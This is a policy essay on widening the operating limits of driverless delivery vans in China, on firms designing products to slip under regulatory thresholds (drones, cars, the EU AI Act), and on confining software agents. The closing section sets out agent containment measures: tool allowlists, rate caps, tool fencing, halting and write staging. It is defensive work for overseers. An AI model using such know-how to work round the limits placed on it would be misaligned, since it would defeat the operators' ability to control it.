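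Competition makes these savings hard to pass up. A van costs 2,000 to 2,500 yuan a month to run, but several platforms were quoting tender prices below 2,000 yuan in November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Price War Endangers Earnings at China’s Driverless Delivery Vehicle Makers*. An operator that accepts such a price loses money unless it finds more work for the van. One idea in the industry is to carry an online retailer's orders by day and a courier firm's by night.

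That plan needs permission to drive at night, which Shenzhen began granting in March 2026. Chen (2026) reported in *From a Dozen Cases of Fruit to Three or Four Tyres* that the number of night routes grew from 2 to 331 within three months. Meituan, a delivery platform with about 200 vans in the city, told Chen that road restrictions make its vans slightly less efficient than vehicles with drivers. Its current vans carry about 200 kg, and it plans larger ones that can take more kinds of goods to more places.

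Many manufacturers now rank road access and regulation as their main problem, according to Economic Daily's *Driverless Delivery Vans Reach the Crossroads of Scale* (2026). This is unsurprising, since their vehicles already work well enough to sell. It also means that regulators will hear mostly from people who want the limits raised, because each pedestrian who might object has much less at stake than a manufacturer does.

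### From the bicycle lane to the main road

Beijing's trial rules are a clear example of the original bargain, lighter oversight in exchange for strict limits. The city manages delivery vans by reference to the rules for non-motor vehicles, such as bicycles, and requires the vans to drive in the bicycle lane at no more than 15 km/h. The accompanying product requirements limit a van's weight to 750 kg and its load to 200 kg.

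Relief from motor vehicle rules is valuable. A motor vehicle in China needs government product approval, safety certification, registration, a licence plate, compulsory insurance and a licensed driver, as Huang (2026) explains in *How Do You Fine a Driverless Van, and Who Is Liable?*. A vehicle without a cab can't easily meet rules written for one with a driver in it.

Beijing kept some oversight. A company must pass a test on a closed site, send live data to a government platform, name a licensed driver for each van and report every quarter on when and why the automated system disengaged. It can run a commercial service only on roads where the same model has already been tested.

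By April 2026, Neolix's vans in Qingdao could carry one tonne at up to 45 km/h, according to China Daily's *Driverless delivery cars transform courier sector* (2026). Qingdao and Beijing have different rules, so the comparison is between two classes of van and doesn't mean that any one vehicle tripled its speed. But both are called "driverless delivery vans", and someone who hears only that name might assume they pose similar risks.

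Tripling the speed multiplies kinetic energy by nine, even if weight stays the same. The Qingdao van's cargo alone can weigh more than a fully loaded Beijing van, which weighs 950 kg. On the pooled injury curve discussed earlier, the chance that a struck pedestrian dies rises from about 1% at 15 km/h to about 20% at 45 km/h.

Stopping distance also grows. Beijing requires a fully loaded van to brake from 15 km/h within 2 metres on a dry road and 3.5 metres on a wet one. A van that brakes equally hard from 45 km/h needs 18 metres on a dry road and about 32 on a wet one. A one-second reaction time brings the wet-road total to 44 metres. Beijing requires sensors that can detect objects 50 metres away, which is ample at 15 km/h but would leave only 6 metres to spare at 45 km/h on a wet road.

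Meanwhile the national fleet grew from about 10,000 vans in 2024 to 47,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to transport association figures in BCCCI's *Autonomous vehicles working in public service sector set to surge* (2026). The 2024 figure is uncertain. China Daily's *Autonomous vehicles find fixed route delivery role* (2026) reports that the State Post Bureau counted just over 6,000 at the end of that year. That count may have left out vans that don't carry parcels. By the middle of 2026 the fleet had passed 55,000, according to Economic Daily.

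The vans are also getting bigger. BCCCI reports that Dongfeng, a state-owned carmaker, has introduced models that carry between 1 and 13.6 tonnes. The largest can carry 68 times the payload that Beijing allows. It is a truck by ordinary standards, and a regulator would have to decide whether it still belongs in a class that began with vehicles driving in the bicycle lane.

A limit can rise a long way without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a city raises its cap from 15 to 45 km/h in steps of 5. The first step increases kinetic energy by 78%, the second by 56% and the last by 27%, so each request looks more modest than the one before. But the last step adds more than twice as much energy as the first. A regulator that compares each proposal only with the current limit may approve a ninefold increase in energy that it would have rejected as a single request. Comparing each proposal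 with the limit that originally justified the lighter rules would avoid this.

### Requirements that stayed behind

In 2026, Dongguan, a manufacturing city next to Shenzhen, published draft rules for consultation that define these vans as "low-speed" vehicles and let them drive at up to 45 km/h. The rules would put the vans in the right-hand motor lane and allow a total weight of up to 3,300 kg. A van at those limits would be too fast for the US low-speed class, which stops at 25 mph (40 km/h) and 3,000 pounds (about 1,360 kg), and more than twice as heavy as that class allows.

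| | Beijing's trial rules | Dongguan's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 15 km/h | 45 km/h |
| Greatest loaded weight | 950 kg | 3,300 kg |
| Kinetic energy at both limits (Beijing = 1) | 1 | 31 |
| Road test before commercial use | 240 hours or 1,000 km | 240 hours or 1,000 km |
| Shortest time to drive 1,000 km | 67 hours | 22 hours |
| Insurance per van | 3 million yuan | 3 million yuan |
| Routine reports | Every three months | Every six months |

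Dongguan's draft is stricter in other ways. It requires a written report within six hours of a crash, and its closed-site tests include pedestrians and cyclists who cross suddenly at night. But it sets the same road test length and insurance amount as Beijing, even though a van at Dongguan's limits has 31 times as much kinetic energy as one at Beijing's. Because the test can be measured in distance, a faster van finishes it sooner. A company with commercial approval in another province or city would need only half as much testing, which a van could complete in about 11 hours at top speed.

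A 1,000 km test reveals little about crash risk. Shenzhen's vans had 0.35 crashes per 10,000 km in July 2026. A model that crashed ten times as often would still have about a 70% chance of completing 1,000 km without a crash, and an 84% chance of completing 500 km. Both cities also require a test period free of traffic violations, which is harder to achieve if somebody checks the footage. The road test can catch obvious faults on a particular route, but it is a weak measure of crash risk at 45 km/h, as it was at 15 km/h.

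Insurance can also lag behind. In June 2026 a driverless delivery van in Qingdao ran into the back of a Tesla and pushed it into a truck. Police held the operator fully responsible. *Driverless Van's Rear-End Crash Sounds an Alarm* (Kong, 2026), a newspaper column, reports that the operator had 3 million yuan of public liability cover meant for places such as industrial parks and shopping centres. Qingdao required 5 million yuan of cover specifically for driverless vehicles on public roads. Kong blames the operator for cutting costs and the local regulator for checking only that the paperwork existed.

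Qingdao had therefore raised its requirement to suit busier roads, but the van was still driving on those roads with a policy suited to closed sites. One case can't establish how common this is, but it does mean that a regulator who widens a domain has to check that each operator meets the new terms, because an operator that qualified under the old ones has little reason to report that it no longer qualifies.

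### What Shenzhen's crash figures can support

Shenzhen comes closer to widening the domain on the basis of evidence. Chen reports that since April 2026 each van there has needed its own identification code and has had to send operating data to a government platform. A local industry association also publishes monthly figures, so outsiders can follow what happens as the number of night routes grows.

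In May, the vans drove 182,000 km and had 0.27 crashes per 10,000 km, down 37% from April, according to Securities Times' *Complaints and Crash Rate Fall Sharply for Shenzhen's Driverless Vehicles*. Residents made 33 complaints. In July, the vans drove just over 200,000 km and had 0.35 crashes per 10,000 km, and there were 60 complaints, according to Huxiu's *Millions Saved, but Who Pays for the Trouble?* (2026). Huxiu described the July rate as a fall, although it was higher than May's.

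Both changes in the crash rate could easily be due to chance, since the rates and distances imply about six crashes in April, five in May and seven in July. The increase in complaints is harder to dismiss, because complaints rose by 82% while distance rose by about 10%. Most were about where the vans stopped. The vans have no legal parking spaces, so they wait on pavements and in front of shops. Such problems tend to grow with the size of a fleet, regardless of how fast its vans drive.

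Huxiu also reports that 91.8% of the vans' operation complied with the rules in July. The association didn't break down the other 8.2%, but Huxiu's author infers that it was mainly vans leaving their registered routes, driving at the wrong speed or running at forbidden times. If even a quarter of it involved leaving the approved domain, the breach rate would be about 2%, enough to double the total harm in the invented example at the start. Pressure to deliver on time gives operators an obvious motive for this kind of breach.

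Comparisons with human drivers are less reliable. Huxiu cites a rate of 1.5 to 2 crashes per 10,000 km for ordinary cars in Chinese cities but warns against comparing it with the vans' 0.35, because the vans drive slowly, mostly on side roads and at quiet times. The reported rate also doesn't separate minor scrapes from serious injuries, the distinction that matters most when speeds rise.

The Shenzhen figures come from an industry body, and China doesn't appear to publish an official national count of crashes involving delivery vans. The vans have driven far enough for such a count to be useful. BCCCI reports that the driving system Dongfeng shares with Zelos, the market leader, has covered more than 130 million km. At Shenzhen's July rate, that distance would have produced about 4,500 crashes. With that many, a regulator could compare 15 km/h vans with 45 km/h ones, or bicycle lanes with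 main roads, and know fairly precisely how much harm each increase in the limit had done. Without a national count, cities are raising limits with little idea of the effect on safety.

### A national standard that police can't enforce

China's Ministry of Public Security tried to get the cities to follow GA/T 2388-2026, a national standard for testing and demonstrating automated vehicles on public roads. The ministry issued the standard in February 2026 and it took effect on 1 July, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial index of the country's rules.

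*China's First Driverless-Vehicle "Traffic Rules" Take Effect* (Yizhan Zhenzhen, 2026), an article from the courier trade, reports that the standard limits delivery vans to 20 km/h on side roads and in bicycle lanes and to 30 km/h on main roads, and bans them from expressways. Operators of existing vans have until August 2027 to comply. These details are somewhat uncertain, because the article says crash data must be kept for at least 30 days, while Huang gives a year.

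If the caps are right, the standard narrows the domain in much of the country. A van has 2.25 times as much kinetic energy at 45 km/h as at 30 km/h. Yet Chen reported in late July that vans in Shenzhen could reach 50 km/h. In September, local limits still ranged from 15 to 45 km/h, according to Dahe Daily's *Traffic Police Complain That "It Doesn't Understand Human Speech"* (2026).

The standard is only a recommendation, so police can use it to judge whether a van complies but can't issue a fine under it. Huang describes a van that police in Jiangxi province stopped on a national highway in May 2026. It had a homemade number plate, no registration and had left its set route. The officers impounded it and summoned the company, but the province had no specific penalty for these offences. When driving outside the domain carries so little penalty, a company can widen the domain without approval.

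Officers also have trouble directing the vans. One police chief told Dahe Daily that when his officers held back traffic for schoolchildren, vans with a green light kept pushing forward until the officers moved the crowd and let the vans through first. Waymo's cars have had trouble with police hand signals too. A van that stays in a quiet bicycle lane will seldom meet an officer directing traffic, so a good record there is poor evidence that it can follow an officer's signals at a busy junction.

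Stronger rules may follow. In August 2026 the national legislature published a draft traffic law that would require automated vehicles to pass a test of compliance with traffic rules before manufacturers can sell them, and the first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and 4 systems takes effect in July 2027, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. Their effect on delivery vans may depend on whether the final law counts the vans as motor vehicles. At least one city, Jining, has already tightened its terms. In October it deleted a clause that had allowed trials of low-speed delivery vehicles outside the normal licence-plate system.

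### Sidewalk robots, motorway driving and Waymo's map

American sidewalk robots followed a path similar to that of China's vans. Virginia passed the first state law for them in 2017, after Starship Technologies, which makes small delivery robots, worked with the bill's sponsors. The law allowed robots of up to 50 pounds, not counting cargo, at up to 10 mph. Pennsylvania's 2020 law allows robots of up to 550 pounds, at up to 12 mph on sidewalks and 25 mph on roads. By then, much larger companies, including FedEx and Amazon, were backing such bills.

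A robot at Pennsylvania's sidewalk limits has about 16 times the kinetic energy of one at Virginia's original limits. Nearly all of the increase comes from weight, so a speed cap alone would not have prevented most of it. Pennsylvania still classes its robots as pedestrians, a legal fiction that is reasonable for something the size of a picnic cooler but much less so for a machine that weighs as much as three adults.

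UN Regulation No. 157, the automated lane keeping rule adopted in 2020, is a better example of how to raise a limit. It covers Level 3 systems on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. It first limited them to 60 km/h, roughly the speed of a motorway traffic jam. In 2022 the UN forum raised the maximum to 130 km/h, which multiplies kinetic energy by 4.7.

The forum raised the technical requirements at the same time. A system approved for 60 km/h must have a forward detection range of at least 46 metres, and one approved for 130 km/h must have a range of at least 150 metres. The new maximum didn't apply automatically to cars that already had approval. German authorities first approved Mercedes-Benz's system for 60 km/h, and the company obtained approval for 95 km/h only in December 2024. Developers therefore have to demonstrate more to get approval for higher speeds,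 although a longer detection range doesn't prove that a car will respond well to what it detects.

On 21 November 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also extended Waymo's permit from the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and roughly the city of Los Angeles to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. A map filed with the state's utilities regulator labels the new territory Waymo's expanded operational design domain.

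Waymo had much stronger evidence than a van company with 1,000 km of testing. It cited data showing 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. But that data came from places where Waymo already operated, and the DMV approved a very large area before the company had a timetable for serving most of it. Beijing is stricter on this point: it allows commercial service only on roads where a company has already tested the same model.

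Oversight didn't get lighter when the area grew. Waymo still needed the utilities regulator's approval before it could carry paying passengers in San Diego. The DMV also kept its power to restrict the permit, and a year later it used that power to take the company's driverless cars off freeways.

### The cost of a frozen domain

If regulators never let a domain grow, they also give up safety gains. Waymo's driverless cars had 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than its human benchmark over 271 million miles, or about 840 fewer in total. Humans would have driven most of those miles if regulators had kept the company to its first quiet neighbourhoods. The size of the loss depends on the benchmark, but it would have been substantial on any reasonable estimate.

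A higher speed limit can reduce the risky overtaking seen around slow shuttles, since a van doing 45 km/h on a 50 km/h street nearly keeps pace with traffic. This may be a good reason to let vans drive faster once they leave the bicycle lane, but it doesn't justify keeping the testing and insurance requirements set for the bicycle lane.

Zhong Weiping, who heads the commercial-vehicle committee of a Chinese automobile trade association, told Economic Daily that standards are useless unless people have first tried them in practice. Watching a van at 15 km/h, for example, doesn't show how it behaves at 45. But the same article argues that standards and supervision must stay ahead as the fleet grows, because the risk grows too.

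These positions don't conflict, because learning doesn't require a large fleet. A hundred vans that each drive 100 km a day cover 3.65 million km a year. At Shenzhen's July rate, they would have about 130 crashes, enough for a city to tell whether a higher speed had made crashes much more common, though perhaps not whether it had made them deadlier. The city could therefore raise the limit for a hundred vans, keep the rest at the old one and compare the two groups before deciding. Companies in a price war won't want to wait a year, but if the city raises the limit for every van at once, it has no slower group to compare against, and many more people are exposed if the decision proves wrong.

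## Can firms design products to fall into the lighter class?

A company that wants a wider domain has to persuade a regulator to move a limit, but it can also design a product that falls just on the lighter side of the existing limit. This is legal and often sensible, though the product may be almost as dangerous as one that faces the full rules.

### When it pays to move under a line

A firm whose product is just over a line gains by redesigning it when

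saving in compliance cost > cost of the redesign

Redesign costs include any sales lost because the product performs worse. If qualifying for the lighter class saves the firm S and each unit of change costs k, the firm gains by redesigning any product that is over the limit by less than S ÷ k.

Suppose a city exempts delivery vans under 1,000 kg from an outside safety test and from crash reporting, which together cost €40,000 per model. Removing weight costs €1,000 per kilogram, so it pays to slim down any model up to 40 kg over the line. If manufacturers would otherwise offer one model at every kilogram, the market changes like this:

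| Weight | Models without the rule | Models with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 960–1,000 kg | 40 | 80 |
| 1,000–1,040 kg | 40 | 0 |
| 1,040–1,080 kg | 40 | 40 |

Economists call this pile-up bunching. The 40 redesigned models are on average about 20 kg, or 2%, lighter, so they have about 2% less energy at any given speed. If harm is proportional to energy and the duties they escaped would have prevented 10% of it, the harm from these models rises by about 9% (0.98 ÷ 0.90). If the duties would have prevented only 1%, the harm falls by about 1%. The redesign improves safety only if the weight loss prevents more harm than the duties would have.

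### Japanese cars that gained weight

The best measurement of this behavior concerns ordinary cars and fuel economy, not AI. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, studied Japanese rules that set easier fuel-economy targets for heavier cars. In their notation, a car of weight *a* must achieve a fuel economy *e* such that

e ≥ σ(a) + κ

Japan's fuel-economy target for cars fell in steps as weight rose, so a carmaker with a model just below a step could get an easier target by making it slightly heavier.

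Ito and Sallee checked whether there were more cars at the steps than a smooth spread of weights would produce. They estimated that manufacturers had made 10% of Japanese vehicles heavier in response to the rules, by an average of 110 kg. This worked against the purpose of the rules, because heavier cars burn more fuel, and it made the cars more dangerous to people outside them. They put the loss to society at around $1 billion a year, which they call a back-of-the-envelope estimate.

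These figures can't be carried over to AI systems, and nobody appears to have published a similar measurement for them. But the theory behind the figures predicts that the distortion grows as the regulated attribute becomes easier to change. Adding 110 kg to a car takes engineering work, while a software company can rewrite its product's stated purpose in an afternoon. There should therefore be more bunching under a rule that sorts AI systems by description than under one that sorts cars by weight.

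Firms don't respond to every threshold this way. In earlier research that Ito and Sallee summarise, livestock farms shrank to stay under a size limit in US federal rules. Researchers found no evidence that firms stayed small to avoid the Clean Air Act, but those firms did tend to locate in counties where its restrictions didn't apply. A regulator who finds no bunching at a threshold may still be losing firms to places with looser rules.

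### Drones that weigh 249 grams

When DJI launched the Mavic Mini in 2019, the drone weighed 249 grams. Several rules in the United States and the European Union change at 250 grams:

| Rule | Under 250 g | Just over 250 g |
|---|---|---|
| Registration for US hobby flights | Not required | Required |
| Remote ID for US hobby flights | Not required | Required |
| Pilot training in the EU | Read the manual | Online course and exam |
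| Flying over bystanders in the EU | Allowed, except over crowds | Pilot must plan to avoid it |

Some duties apply to both classes. US commercial pilots must register a drone of any weight, and in the EU the operator of a light drone with a camera usually has to register.

The 250-gram line has a basis in physics. In 2015 a task force advising the FAA calculated that a 250-gram object falling at about 25 metres per second has 80 joules of energy. It estimated that a blow to the head with that much energy has a 30% chance of killing a person. But the danger rises gradually with weight, and a 251-gram drone would hit the ground with less than 2% more energy than a 249-gram drone of the same shape.

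Japan provides the clearest evidence that DJI designed drones to stay under a weight threshold. Before 2022, Japan's rules began at 200 grams, and DJI sold a 199-gram Mavic Mini there with a smaller battery that let it fly for 18 minutes instead of 30. DJI evidently judged that buyers would accept 40% less flying time to avoid the rules. In 2022 Japan lowered its threshold to 100 grams, too light for a drone of this type, and DJI's later Mini models there went back to about 249 grams. The United Kingdom also lowered its main threshold to 100 grams in January 2026.

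A user can undo the redesign. DJI later sold an optional battery for the Mini 3 Pro that extended the drone's flight time from 34 to 47 minutes and raised its weight to about 290 grams. An owner who fits the battery has to notice that different rules then apply.

The 250-gram threshold has probably made small drones safer for people on the ground, because DJI had to make them lighter to get below it. Weight predicts other hazards less well. The drone that damaged a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles weighed less than 250 grams, and pilots who never had to take a course may know less about closed airspace.

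### Calling it driver assistance

A car company can change a product's class by making a human responsible for watching the road. Under SAE International's scale, the manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do. No test determines whether a system is Level 2 or Level 4.

In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a state testing permit. California's definition of an autonomous vehicle excluded systems that needed a human to monitor them, and Uber argued that this exempted its cars, which had an employee behind the wheel. The permit cost $150 but required $5 million of insurance or equivalent cover, crash reports within ten days and a yearly report on how often the human had to take over. A week after the launch, the California DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which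 required no such permit.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board listed insufficient state oversight of testing among the contributing factors. California's rules might not have prevented the crash, but the case shows that a human behind the wheel may add little safety if nobody checks that they are watching the road.

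Tesla classes Full Self-Driving as Level 2 driver assistance, although the system can steer through city junctions. Customers have therefore used it on California's streets without the takeover reports that companies file for automated test vehicles. In 2025 Tesla also began selling rides in the San Francisco Bay Area with a human driver supervising the system, under a permit for ordinary chauffeured cars. NHTSA's standing federal order on crash reports, as amended in 2025, requires companies to report many minor collisions involving automated driving systems but only more serious ones involving driver assistance.

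The label can reflect a real difference in risk, because an attentive driver catches some of the system's mistakes. Tesla's crash record, discussed earlier, is a reason to check how attentive drivers are. The label also limits what a company can sell. A robotaxi firm that wants to stop paying drivers has to accept the rules for automated driving, while a carmaker can rely on its customers to supervise without pay. The incentive to choose the lighter class is therefore strongest for privately owned cars, where it is also hardest for the regulator to check that anyone is supervising.

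Marketing gives a carmaker the opposite incentive, since a system that seems to drive itself is easier to sell. In December 2025 the California DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving had misled buyers. A regulator can make it harder for a company to claim the lighter class for a product while advertising it as more capable, by treating advertisements as evidence of what the product is for, as the EU does for AI systems.

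### Intended purpose under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law requires an outside body to assess. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, essential services and border control. Cars mostly come under separate vehicle law, so the list matters most for software.

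The intended purpose is the use that the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider therefore largely determines its system's class, just as a carmaker defines its own cars' operational design domain (ODD).

Staying out of the high-risk class can save a firm money. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the European Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs for certain high-risk systems. If that is about right, a firm with ten such systems could save roughly €240,000 to €400,000. Editing a manual costs much less than that.

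Even when a system's purpose is on the list, Article 6(3) lets the provider conclude that it isn't high-risk if it meets any one of four conditions. The table gives examples from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), shortened here:

| The system is intended to | May qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Ranking the applicants |
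| Improve the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detect patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Checking past benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Replacing a decision without proper human review |
| Prepare for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

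The conditions for the lighter class are all meant to identify systems that don't materially influence decisions about people. Once a system meets one of them, the provider doesn't have to assess its risk separately, though the European Commission accepts that some risks might remain. The conditions are therefore a proxy for risk, like a drone's weight, although an inspector can't simply measure them.

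A system that profiles people doesn't qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. A tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions might qualify under the third condition, but it is high-risk if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

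A provider doesn't need prior approval to use an exemption, but it must record its assessment before launching the system, including the intended purpose, the condition it relies on and why the system doesn't profile anyone. It must also register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this registration, but lawmakers kept it after EU data-protection bodies objected, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, simplifies the database entry but calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". National authorities can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

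However, the database has a large gap. It covers systems that are on the list but exempt under Article 6(3). A provider that decides its system isn't on the list doesn't have to register it, so an authority may not know there is anything to check.

The 2026 law also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components. Any bunching around Article 6(3) will therefore be hard to measure for some time.

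### Disclaimers, human review and split systems

The draft guidelines would block some easy ways of avoiding the high-risk class. A provider couldn't avoid it by banning high-risk uses in its terms of service while its examples or advertising promote them. If the provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission would treat the intended purpose as including high-risk uses, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable. The provider would have to exclude those uses clearly and consistently in all its materials.

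Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the class either. A system that ranks job applicants is still high-risk even if a manager makes the final choice. Under the rules for cars, by contrast, human supervision can move a system from the automated driving class to driver assistance. The EU approach prevents providers from escaping their duties by promising supervision that may never happen. But it gives firms less reason to add a human who would catch mistakes, though the Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

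A provider might also try to split a system into parts that each seem harmless. Suppose a hiring agent has four modules, which convert applications to text, remove duplicates, look up the job requirements and rank the candidates. The first three might qualify for an exemption on their own. But under the draft guidelines, the whole agent is high-risk because the modules together influence who gets the job. Only parts that are genuinely separable and don't feed into the decision can keep an exemption.

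These rules are sensible, but their force is uncertain. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026), the Commission was due to publish the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the draft appeared only on 19 May. It was open for comment until 23 July.

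### How uncertain the classes are

Companies have found it hard to work out which class their AI systems are in. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German research group, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in business under the proposed Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and couldn't classify the other 40%. That makes the class much less predictable than a weight limit, although the unclear share may be smaller now because the study predates the final text of Article 6(3) and the Commission's examples.

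The length of the guidance also suggests that the boundary isn't clear. The European Commission used nearly 150 pages to explain the list of sensitive uses, including about eight pages on the Article 6(3) exemption. The examples in the guidance should help firms whose products resemble them. But uncertainty leaves other firms room to choose the interpretation that suits them, and a cautious firm may take on duties that a bolder rival with a similar product avoids.

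The European Parliament and Council had a similar problem with safety components, and acknowledged that the original definition wasn't clear enough for providers to apply. Under the 2026 law, a system has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes systems meant solely for convenience or efficiency. The draft guidelines also consider what happens when a system fails. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the example of software that makes a gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently, which may count as a safety component if a failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. For this kind of product, a test based on failure is a better proxy than one based on purpose, because the provider can't change the consequences of a failure by describing the software differently.

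### Agents whose use isn't known in advance

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that classes based on intended use suit AI agents badly. The Act assumes that a provider can define a system's limits at launch and that its risks will stay fairly stable. A general-purpose agent can plan, use new tools and adapt to new tasks, so the provider may not know what customers will do with it. An agent with serious effects on people could therefore stay outside the Act's main duties because nobody described it as high-risk.

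In one example, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its office. At first Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices. But when the same system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The stated purpose was almost the same in both places, so it was a poor guide to how the agent would perform. Running a vending machine isn't a high-risk use, but an agent that screens tenants or allocates shifts could be just as inconsistent.

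Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that the draft guidelines partly answer this objection, because a provider that sells an agent for every purpose must either accept the high-risk duties or consistently exclude the sensitive uses. Many providers will probably exclude them because that costs less. If a customer then adapts the agent for hiring, the customer legally becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must normally give the customer technical documents and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the agent for such uses.

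A well-worded exclusion can therefore move the duties to a customer who knows the setting but may know little about the model. Like a warning in a car's manual, the exclusion also does little to prevent the use it prohibits. It would be reasonable to expect a provider that wants credit for the exclusion to look for prohibited uses and act on them.

The objection is weaker for specialised products. A tool that only sorts applications into folders has a stable purpose that an inspector can check by running it. Classifying such a tool by its intended use is reasonable, even if that method works badly for an agent that can do many different jobs. The next section covers classifications that rely more on what agents can do.

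### The case for bright lines

A clear threshold is easy to apply. An inspector can weigh a drone in seconds, and a designer knows which rules will apply to a product before spending any money on it. Case-by-case review might match oversight to risk better, but it takes time and expertise that regulators often lack. It can also favor large companies that can afford to argue every case.

Some gaming can be acceptable in return for these benefits. Ito and Sallee simulated alternatives to the Japanese rules and found that, when firms couldn't trade compliance credits, weight-based targets were more efficient than a single target for every car, despite the distortion, because a single target would have cost some manufacturers far more to meet than others. A single target with trading was more efficient still. A rule that firms respond to can therefore be worth keeping, though it may be worth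 looking for a design that achieves the same end with less distortion.

Redesigning a product to meet a limit can also be what the regulator wants. Nuro's delivery vehicle fits the US low-speed class because it can't exceed 25 mph, which limits how hard it can hit anyone. If DJI would otherwise have built a 300-gram drone, the 249-gram version is 17% lighter. A company that removes the ranking feature from a hiring tool, so that it only files applications, reduces the software's influence over who gets a job. In each case the firm changed something that causes harm. A firm that changes only its product's description doesn't deserve lighter oversight, even if it meets the wording of the rule.

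Regulators can also reduce the reward for bunching. In the van example, the city could replace the single €40,000 jump in duties with four thresholds 100 kg apart, each adding €10,000. Manufacturers would remove at most 10 kg to get under any one threshold. Forty models would still move, ten at each threshold, but each model would avoid only a quarter of the duties. The city would have more thresholds to administer, so it would lose some of the simplicity that made a single threshold attractive. It could instead require crash reports for all vans. Manufacturers would then save less by moving under the threshold, and the city could find out whether lighter vans cause less harm.

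## Can a software agent be confined as a vehicle can?

An inspector can test a limit on what software can do more easily than a claim about its purpose. If a company says its hiring agent cannot reject candidates, the inspector can try to make it reject one. Operators already put such limits on software agents, and the limits are similar enough to those on vehicles that a regulator might offer the same relief.

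### Vehicle limits in software

A software agent acts through tools, which are programs it can call to search a database, send a message or make a payment. The operator can give it a short list of tools and restrict the sites and records that each one can reach. These limits are the closest equivalent to a geofence. A speed limit corresponds to a cap on spending or actions per hour, and a fixed route corresponds to a set workflow, in which ordinary code determines the order of the steps and the AI model only carries out each one.

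| Vehicle limit | Software counterpart | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geofence | Allowed list of tools, sites and data | What the agent can reach directly | What other systems do with its output |
| Top speed | Cap on spending or on actions per hour | The number of harmful actions before someone steps in | The harm from a single action |
| Fixed route | Set workflow | The order of the steps | What the agent reads and writes at each step |

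A rate cap is less like a speed limit than it first appears. A vehicle's speed affects how badly each collision injures someone, whereas a cap of 20 emails an hour doesn't make any one email less harmful. It limits how many go out before a person notices a problem:

most harmful actions before a stop = actions per hour × hours until someone notices

If an agent can send at most 40 emails every two hours and its owner checks that often, at most 40 bad emails go out between checks. Without the cap, the agent could write to all 2,000 people in an address book within minutes. But one email with a customer database attached could do more damage than the other 39 together. A spending cap is closer to a speed limit, because it also restricts how much a single purchase can cost.

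The strength of any of these limits depends on where the operator puts it. A limit in the model's written instructions holds only if the model follows it, like a rule in a driver's manual. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, recommend building the limit into the tool, which they call tool fencing. The operator can restrict which targets a tool reaches, such as a single set of documents, or which values it accepts, such as a form that rejects any entry in a field reserved for a human. The tool blocks any other request before it has an outside effect. This works however the model behaves, provided the tool itself is sound.

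In some ways an operator can confine software more precisely than a vehicle. A car has to estimate whether the water ahead is too deep, but a tool can check a requested address against a list and get an exact answer. The operator can also log every request, which makes attempts to leave the domain easy to count. Tests can be repeated thousands of times without endangering anyone.

Stopping safely can still be difficult. A halted agent doesn't block traffic, but one halted while moving 10,000 customer records between two systems may leave half of them in each. For software, the equivalent of a minimal risk condition is a state from which a person can finish the work or undo it. Safin and Balta suggest write staging, in which the agent writes to a provisional record that becomes official only after a separate step. If the agent fails halfway, the operator discards the provisional record. The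 Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which is responsible for Australia's cyber security, includes ways to interrupt or halt an agent among its suggested safeguards, along with live monitoring and logs. Being able to halt an agent is much more useful if the operator has also planned what state the work will be in afterwards.

### An agent that only drafts email

An agent might be able to read one person's inbox and save draft replies, but have no web browser and no tool for sending or deleting messages. The owner reads every draft and decides whether to send it.

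Limiting an agent to drafting text for human review is a tight restriction. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) puts such drafting in the lowest of its four risk tiers because a person can easily check the result. That is a reasonable starting point, but review does not prevent all harm.

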